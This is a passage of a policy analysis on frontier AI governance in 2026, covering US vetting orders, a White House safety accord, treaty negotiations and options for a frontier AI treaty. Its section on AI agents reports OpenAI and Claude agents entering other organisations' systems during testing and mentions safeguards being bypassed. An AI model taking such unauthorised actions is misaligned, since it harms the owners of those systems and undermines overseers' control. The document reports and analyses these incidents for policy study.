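The practice grew after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order addresses only cyber risks and rules out using these provisions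 to create a mandatory licence. Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security, a US law and policy site.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the rule covered the company's own foreign employees, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

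The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* links the order to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

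At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues from this sequence that the system is voluntary in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the best-known later analysis, published by Lawfare in October, so the two articles are not independent evidence. The administration had finished the voluntary framework by early August but refused to publish it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies would see the details.

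"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the effect, since a developer that ignored the government could expect to lose its foreign customers. But a licensing system normally has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* found no published criteria or deadlines, and no legal basis beyond government pressure and companies' judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require written findings and to make emergency orders expire after 30 days. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that a government able to block a company's revenue could extract political concessions, including limits on speech.

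Government vetting is therefore only partly established in American law. The access scheme is voluntary, and the June order relied on an old export statute that Congress did not write for AI services. China's security assessments for some public AI services are formally stronger because they are compulsory. Both governments now want some say before a model reaches the public, much as the two leading space powers once both wanted their satellites to be able to fly over other countries. But each government vets models for its own purposes, and neither has to share its findings with the other.

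The order was also state practice with effects far beyond the United States. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would harm the economies that rely on American AI and the companies selling it. This was an objection to economic damage rather than a claim that the order was unlawful. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the order was an unpublished letter that never appeared in the Federal Register, and that no government can recall the leading Chinese models in the same way because they can be downloaded and run anywhere.

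The episode has mixed effects on treaty talks. It showed that a government can halt the deployment of a frontier model within hours, at least when the company keeps the model on its own servers. It also gave Washington less reason to close the legal gap, since the US government can cut off foreign users without asking anyone, and gave countries that depend on American models more reason to close it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter to any future inspectorate.

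### A pledge that is "morally binding"

AI companies began making voluntary pledges to the White House in July 2023, when seven promised President Biden that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. The latest pledge is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026 (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops frontier models. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

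Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently, and a committee of the board will oversee all of this. None of these measures requires a company to stop training or withhold a model, whereas the Seoul commitments did in extreme cases. The accord also has fewer signatories than the Seoul commitments, and none from China.

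The accord sets no consequences for a company that breaks it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies grading only their own. The outside audits add to what California requires, provided the auditors can publish bad results, which a voluntary accord cannot guarantee.

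No legislature has turned the accord into law, though the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The accord could gain legal force sooner if a company copies the four layers into its published framework, because California can then fine the company for not following them.

The US government's position on the companies' promises is state practice, though the promises themselves are not. A week earlier at the United Nations, Trump and President Milei of Argentina had rejected regulation in advance, while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles. MercoPress reads the accord as Washington's position put into practice. A government that wants to avoid binding rules can now point to a signed document as its alternative, which makes it easier to do without a treaty.

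### AI agents in other people's systems

An AI agent is a model that takes many steps on its own, such as searching websites and running programs. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal held no sensitive data and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

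The breach that drew worldwide attention began on 9 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

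Outsiders learned of most of these incidents because the companies chose to report them. But OpenAI acknowledged some only after others had made them public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The Australian government announced the Medicare breach in September, three months after it happened, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate.

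Existing law would not have closed this gap. California counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, so a breach like the Australian one would probably not qualify. Even if it did, the report would go to Californian officials, who have no duty to pass it to the country affected. No treaty requires governments to warn one another about AI incidents, as the 1986 convention does for nuclear accidents.

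Australia set up a task force to review its procedures and began a forensic investigation. It also took its concern to OpenAI's chief executive, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into govt website* (2026). That complaint went to a company rather than another state, although Australian diplomats may also have raised the matter privately with Washington.

The European Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October because it found the documents they had volunteered inadequate, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It asked, among other things, whether the companies test models in environments that the models cannot leave, and whether the breaches had reached organisations in the EU. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing'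 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission adopted that view and the courts upheld it, a law about products on the market would apply to some of what happens inside a laboratory.

OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, and Albanese called the breach unacceptable. Both treated unauthorised access as wrong, so these incidents do not suggest that agents are gaining a right to enter foreign systems. It is less settled what the government of the developer's country owes the victims. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. But in 1949 the International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case, between Britain and Albania, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. After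 July the US government knew that such tests could escape. If the affected governments keep treating each breach as a matter between themselves and a company, they will find it harder to argue later that the host state should have prevented it.

### A template or a floor?

On an optimistic reading, these practices save negotiators time. Safety frameworks could give them a starting point, as the 1985 guidelines on nuclear accidents did after Chernobyl, because companies and regulators in Europe, the United States and China already use similar documents. Just Security makes a similar case for the June executive order, describing the classified benchmark as a foundation for mandatory review because a government cannot enforce a threshold until it can measure when a model has crossed it.

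On a pessimistic reading, the regulated companies are setting the minimum standard, and lawmakers will struggle to raise it. California offers some support for this. Its vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the law that passed in 2025 mostly requires them to write down and follow their own rules. Downs and colleagues would call such a law shallow, because it asks for little that the largest companies were not already doing. OpenAI's proposal would go further and turn the state rules into a maximum.

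Europe is the main evidence against the pessimistic reading. The Code of Practice started from the same company frameworks and kept their promise to stop, but it made outside testing the norm and set short deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU could do this partly because its legislature had already imposed a binding duty to reduce risks, so companies were negotiating over how to comply, not whether to. The June export order also counts against the pessimistic reading, since the government shut off access to Anthropic's model despite the company's argument that it was not unusually dangerous. Company practice seems to set the rules until officials become alarmed, and then to have much less influence.

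Companies have the most influence where governments cannot observe events directly, such as incidents during testing. The developer decides what counts as an incident, when to report it and how much to reveal. A government that accepts those reports as sufficient will have little evidence of its own to bring to treaty talks.

Even on the optimistic reading, the template lacks a treaty's hardest article. The frameworks show how to tie safeguards to a threshold, but each company sets its own threshold. American and Chinese negotiators could copy the structure in weeks, but they would still have to agree on what level of risk is intolerable and who gets to measure it.

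## How fast have negotiations on AI moved so far?

Governments have discussed AI on four main tracks: talks on weapons that choose their own targets, a European human rights convention, a UN forum open to every state, and direct talks between the United States and China. Only the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has finished a treaty, which was still not in force in September 2026. No track has produced an agreement among states to negotiate limits on frontier training.

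| Track | Start | Latest result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First Geneva meeting, May 2014 | Two more years of talks, November 2026 | 12 years 6 months |
| Council of Europe convention | Drafting began, 2022 | Text adopted, May 2024 | About 2 years |
| United Nations | Promise of a panel and a dialogue, September 2024 | First Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 21 months |
| United States and China | First official AI talks, May 2024 | Agreement on an incident channel, September 2026 | 28 months |

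### Weapons that choose their own targets

Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Not all of these weapons use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, and few have much to do with frontier models. But governments have discussed them for longer than any other AI-related subject, and the United States and China both take part in the talks.

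Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, raised the issue of autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, in an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, cites this as a case where the UN began discussing the risks of AI early, long before chatbots. In May 2014 governments took up the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The first meetings were informal, and a group of government experts took over in 2017.

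UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Before the convention's five-yearly review conference that November, the expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but did not say whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

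The conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November with a weaker decision. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the experts will spend two years developing an instrument rather than negotiating one. They will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But states still have no negotiating mandate after twelve and a half years, which is already more than four times as long as the average finished multilateral agreement took, by Guest's figures.

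Most governments had supported a call to negotiate a month earlier, when 163 states backed it in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States also opposed binding rules. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, says Russia took this position because it wants more freedom to develop such weapons, and that the United States and other leading developers want the same.

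Both governments have also long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law does apply to autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that commanders will find it hard to obey these rules if they cannot predict or limit what a weapon will do. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where.

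The Red Cross has the stronger argument. Existing rules specify what a commander must achieve, but states have not agreed which machines make that impossible. Nuclear weapons law has the same kind of gap.

Russia's legal position also depends on the subject, as it wants a new treaty in the cyber talks but says existing rules are sufficient in the weapons talks. Its interests explain the difference better than legal theory does. A weapons treaty would restrict its army, which is fighting a war with large numbers of drones, whereas Russia could use a cyber treaty to keep out foreign information.

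Military use does not always lead a government to oppose a treaty, though. Ukraine depends on drones at least as much as Russia does, yet LB.ua lists it among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine may have expected Russia to block the protocol anyway, or it may have cared more about Western support.

The weapons talks also show that an early start is not enough. In 2014 few governments could have known who would gain most from autonomous weapons, so the veil of uncertainty should have made agreement easier. The same convention had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. The talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a ban, and some armies have probably now used drones that can strike without human approval. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The delay has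 given armies and manufacturers time to invest in these weapons.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could leave the forum and write their own treaty, as the landmine campaigners did after 1996, but the states that blocked the mandate would probably stay out.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe began drafting its convention on AI in 2022. Its 46 members worked with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Two years is quick for more than fifty parties to agree on a text, and faster than the average trade agreement between a few parties.

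The convention requires its parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public bodies and companies working on their behalf. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations directly or take its own measures against the risks. The Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua describes the second option as ensuring an equivalent level of protection.

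The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very large model and keep it in the laboratory outside the convention's scope, except perhaps for tests that carry those risks. The drafters left out the activities that governments would have fought over most, as negotiators of quick treaties usually do.

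Even so, ratification has been slow. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. By September 2026, two years after it opened for signature, only the EU had ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report on an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The European Parliament had approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU had an advantage over other signatories because its AI Act already contained more detailed rules.

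Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments express support for a principle. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have all signed, which gave each a reputation for supporting AI rules without requiring immediate changes at home. Portfolio suggests two reasons for the delay in ratification. Governments need parliamentary votes, legal reviews and sometimes new laws before they can ratify. Some may also be wary because, once the convention is in force, a conference of parties would interpret its obligations and monitor how governments carry them out.

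The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents had a similarly low threshold for entry into force and took effect within weeks, but it was a response to Chernobyl, and no comparable event preceded the AI convention. The United States signed the AI convention under President Biden, but President Trump's opposition to global rules makes ratification unlikely.

### The United Nations: a panel, a dialogue and several calls

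In the non-binding Global Digital Compact of September 2024, all UN members promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global discussion of how to govern it. The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call it the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN members. They also note that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term.

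The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the 40-member panel. Its first report warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI's risks is clear. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's scientific work. Ozone scientists helped bring about a treaty partly by telling governments how much they needed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. If the AI panel keeps to its present role, negotiators will have to get such advice elsewhere.

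The consultations before the dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank first the need to build countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments therefore worry less about a lack of rules than about a lack of access to the technology. Dwan, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, recalls that developing countries suspected talk of safety might be a way to deny them AI, as some thought nuclear non-proliferation rules had denied them technology. She now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety.

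Outside the official process, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its organisers launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The deadline gave governments 15 months, about half the average length of a successful trade negotiation, and no talks on such limits had started. With less than a month left, governments have not opened formal negotiations on them.

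### What the September call asked for

Governments responded more clearly a year later, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Støre said that AI companies' concerns about their systems had prompted the call, and compared the international body he had in mind to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call also mentions recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems.

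News reports differ on how many countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its official list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland listed twice because its president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The list remains open to other leaders.

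Reports have also made the call sound stronger than it is. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a demand for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the call's text. The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, but did not promise to pass laws requiring it. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They did not ask for a slowdown or a treaty, and asked UN members only to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

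Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. The record of past treaties supports his view of the timing, and prosecutors can investigate a break-in without a new treaty. But laws against hacking apply after something has gone wrong, and neither they nor the EU's AI Act lets anyone stop a dangerous training run in another country. Governments could also enforce existing laws while they negotiate a treaty.

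Singapore went a little further. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He offered no draft and presented the convention as one of several options, though headlines called it a proposal. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, and wanted shared rules instead, comparing them to traffic lights that drivers understand in any country. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

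Adding limits to a framework treaty can take years. Governments negotiated the UN's climate convention, the obvious model for a treaty on AI, in about 15 months and signed it in June 1992. Its first protocol with binding targets for cutting emissions didn't take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified that protocol.

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the same meeting, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date", but China did not sign the September call.

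The United States and China have also been gathering partners separately. In June, at a summit on securing supply chains for chips and minerals, the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement in favour of growth through AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues describe the Chinese plan as an alternative structure for governing AI. Because it is so far mainly a platform for cooperation and development, other states could not rely on it to limit Chinese companies.

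### The United States and China

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement, but it ruled out a specific use of AI.

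The talks resumed under Trump, who met Xi three times in 2026. At the first summit, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the governments announced new channels for consultation. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the channels would deliver. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai were more hopeful and wrote that the meeting had helped bring AI into the two countries' regular strategic dialogue.

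The Washington summit in September produced more definite results. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which is to meet again by November, and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says the leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also mentions a dialogue and a channel but still uses the term AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

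The governments agreed to the channel nine weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if an American company's agent got into Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

But published accounts leave it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. Some commentators compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which had more detailed written terms from the start. In June 1963,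 eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum with an annex that specified the cable route and the equipment.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump had little interest in going further, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

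Two months later Trump sounded different. Before the leaders met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that super intelligence might be "too super" and that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, noted that Trump had given no details of what the guardrails would cover, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

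| Date | What leaders announced | What the public accounts specify |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | The decision to use them stays with humans |
| May 2026 | Channels for consultation | Little on AI |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Next exchange by November; no definition of an incident |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | No content or timetable |

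The US and Chinese governments have held talks on and off for 31 months since the Geneva meeting, slightly longer than the average regional trade agreement took from start to finish. They weren't negotiating for much of that time, so the figure reflects their reluctance to start more than how fast they bargain. Once both presidents wanted a channel, they quickly agreed on the idea. They have another opportunity at the G20 summit of large economies near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI.

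Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. If he is right on both points, a lead can make a government more willing to talk but less willing to accept limits, so progress on a dialogue is weak evidence of progress towards a treaty.

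### Did the lack of rules draw states in?

The legal gap alone did not lead governments to negotiate. Frontier AI had no binding international rules in 2023, 2024 or 2025 either, and governments mostly produced principles and commitments in those years. The Red Lines campaign pointed to the gap in September 2025 and gave governments a deadline, but they did not start negotiations. A year later, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems and company leaders had called for a slowdown, 20 countries signed a statement naming frontier models. The difference was the evidence of harm, which made the gap look more dangerous.

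The harm also explains why the first practical result between the two leading powers was an incident channel. Neither government gains from mistaking the other's runaway agent for an attack, and they can prevent that without giup a model or a data centre. Their interests are much further apart on training limits.

The United States may hold its position because it is comfortable with the legal gap. This is a good explanation, since Trump has said as much. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to the UN panel's report. Washington can also cut off foreign users of American models on its own, as it did in June. In the bargaining example, a state in that situation rejects any treaty that leaves it worse off than the legal gap does.

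China's position is less clear. Its diplomats ask for global rules, which suggests that Beijing dislikes the legal gap. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that a slowdown binding China and the United States would freeze the race while the Americans were still ahead. China is catching up in models and adding electricity supply faster, so it would be accepting limits just as its advantages began to count. Beijing therefore has reason to postpone limits, even as it calls for global rules. Fu's insistence on consensus would also let China, like any other state, block a rule it disliked.

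The explanation fits other absences less well. The United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the September call either, though none has companies that could match the American leaders on their own. Burnham had plans for a separate agreement, and France had invited AI executives to its G7 summit in June. Governments may decline to sign a statement because they prefer their own initiative or do not want to annoy Washington, so a missing signature does not prove that a government is content with the legal gap.

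Signing is also weak evidence, because it required little of the 20 countries. None of them is home to a leading frontier developer, and the text's heaviest demands fall on companies based elsewhere. Their support still matters because they could join an inspectorate and help fund it, but inspectors would need access to data centres in the United States and China.

Across the four tracks, talks also moved fastest where states had least to give up. More than fifty governments could agree on a human rights convention in two years because they had exempted defence and most research. The weapons talks threatened something that armies wanted, and after more than six times as long they still have no negotiating mandate. The forum's consensus rule made this worse by giving each reluctant state a veto. In talks between the United States and China, each country has a veto even without such a rule,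 because a limit on frontier training needs both.

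## What could make a frontier AI treaty quicker, and at what cost?

Researchers have proposed several ways to speed up a frontier AI treaty. Each saves time at a particular stage, so a government's choice among them should depend on where it expects delays. None would help if the United States or China refused to start talks.

| Shortcut | What it shortens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| US-China deal, opened to others later | Drafting and bargaining | Other states get little say |
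| Executive agreement | Ratification in the United States | Later presidents can drop it more easily |
| Provisional application | The wait between signature and entry into force | States can stop applying it at short notice |
| Framework convention | The first round of talks | Limits on training come later, if at all |
| Text prepared in advance | Drafting | Its numbers go out of date |
| Fixed term | Bargaining | The parties must bargain again when it ends |

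### Starting with two countries

A useful treaty on frontier training needs only two countries at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of one. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people until researchers can make it safe. Under the draft, the United States and China form a council that sets policy, approves inspections and amends the treaty, and each can veto any decision. Other states can join and suggest amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them.

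Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. That would give the two governments about as much time to bring in the rest of the world as an ordinary multilateral negotiation takes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly grew out of a joint American and Soviet draft. Nearly every state joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. Holdouts would be a greater problem for an AI treaty if, as Scher and colleagues fear, a single dangerous system anywhere threatens everyone. They expect the two powers to persuade other states with security guarantees and access to computing power, and to use sanctions if those fail.

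*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes starting with India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU, which could together require testing and independent audits from any company that wants to sell in their markets. They would not have to wait for the US or China. But the requirements would not reach models that companies keep for internal use, and the US can also put pressure on these countries, since in June its government cut off foreign users of two American models within hours.

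### Getting round ratification

A US president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law as a ratified treaty does. This requires either existing legal powers or simple majorities in both houses of Congress. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed such an agreement, freezing their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Congress approved it by joint resolution, and it took effect in October, less than five months after signature.

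Treaties that the Senate approved tend to stay in force longer than executive agreements, though partly because governments intended some of those agreements to be short-lived. Senate approval does not guarantee that a treaty will last. For example, the United States left a ratified treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019.

The shortcut may also save less time than it seems to. American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any arms control agreement that limits US forces or weapons in a militarily significant way, and lawyers would argue over whether a limit on AI training counts. A president acting alone might also lack the power to stop a private company's training run, so Congress would probably have to pass a law anyway.

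States can also start applying a treaty before they ratify it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this "provisional application" if the negotiators agree to it. The GATT trade rules applied only provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced them in 1995. States could provisionally apply an AI treaty's simplest duties, such as reporting incidents and announcing large training runs, and leave the training limit until they had ratified the treaty. Otherwise, waiting for ratification can delay a treaty's work. Portfolio notes that the institutions of the Council of Europe's AI convention cannot start work until more parties ratify it.

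The drawback is that a state can usually end provisional application by giving notice that it will not ratify. Governments have also become wary of provisional application. Russia signed an energy investment treaty in 1994, applied it provisionally and never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal nevertheless held that the treaty had bound Russia, and ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

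### Agreeing on the framework first

A framework convention shortens the first round of talks by postponing the limits. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the lawyers Villalobos and Maas think it may be the most practical form for a global AI treaty, but they warn that many framework conventions have achieved little. They recommend a hybrid, with a wide scope and some firm duties where states already agree.

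Testing and incident reporting are the obvious candidates, since the EU and several American states already require some form of them. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, foreign and company rules, finds that governments agree on the outline and disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation. The EU and California, for example, have different rules on incident reporting. A hybrid convention would have to settle these differences in the first round, so it would take longer than a pure framework, and it would still leave the training limit to a later protocol.

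### A text in the drawer

Starting from a draft saves negotiators time, but in the quickest treaties a draft never settled the hardest article. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Developers could continue training existing models, but only up to 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training it again would be illegal.

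The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. The limit is 16 because that many H100s, which can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, would have to run at full speed for two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so an owner could still hide smaller runs that should have had approval.

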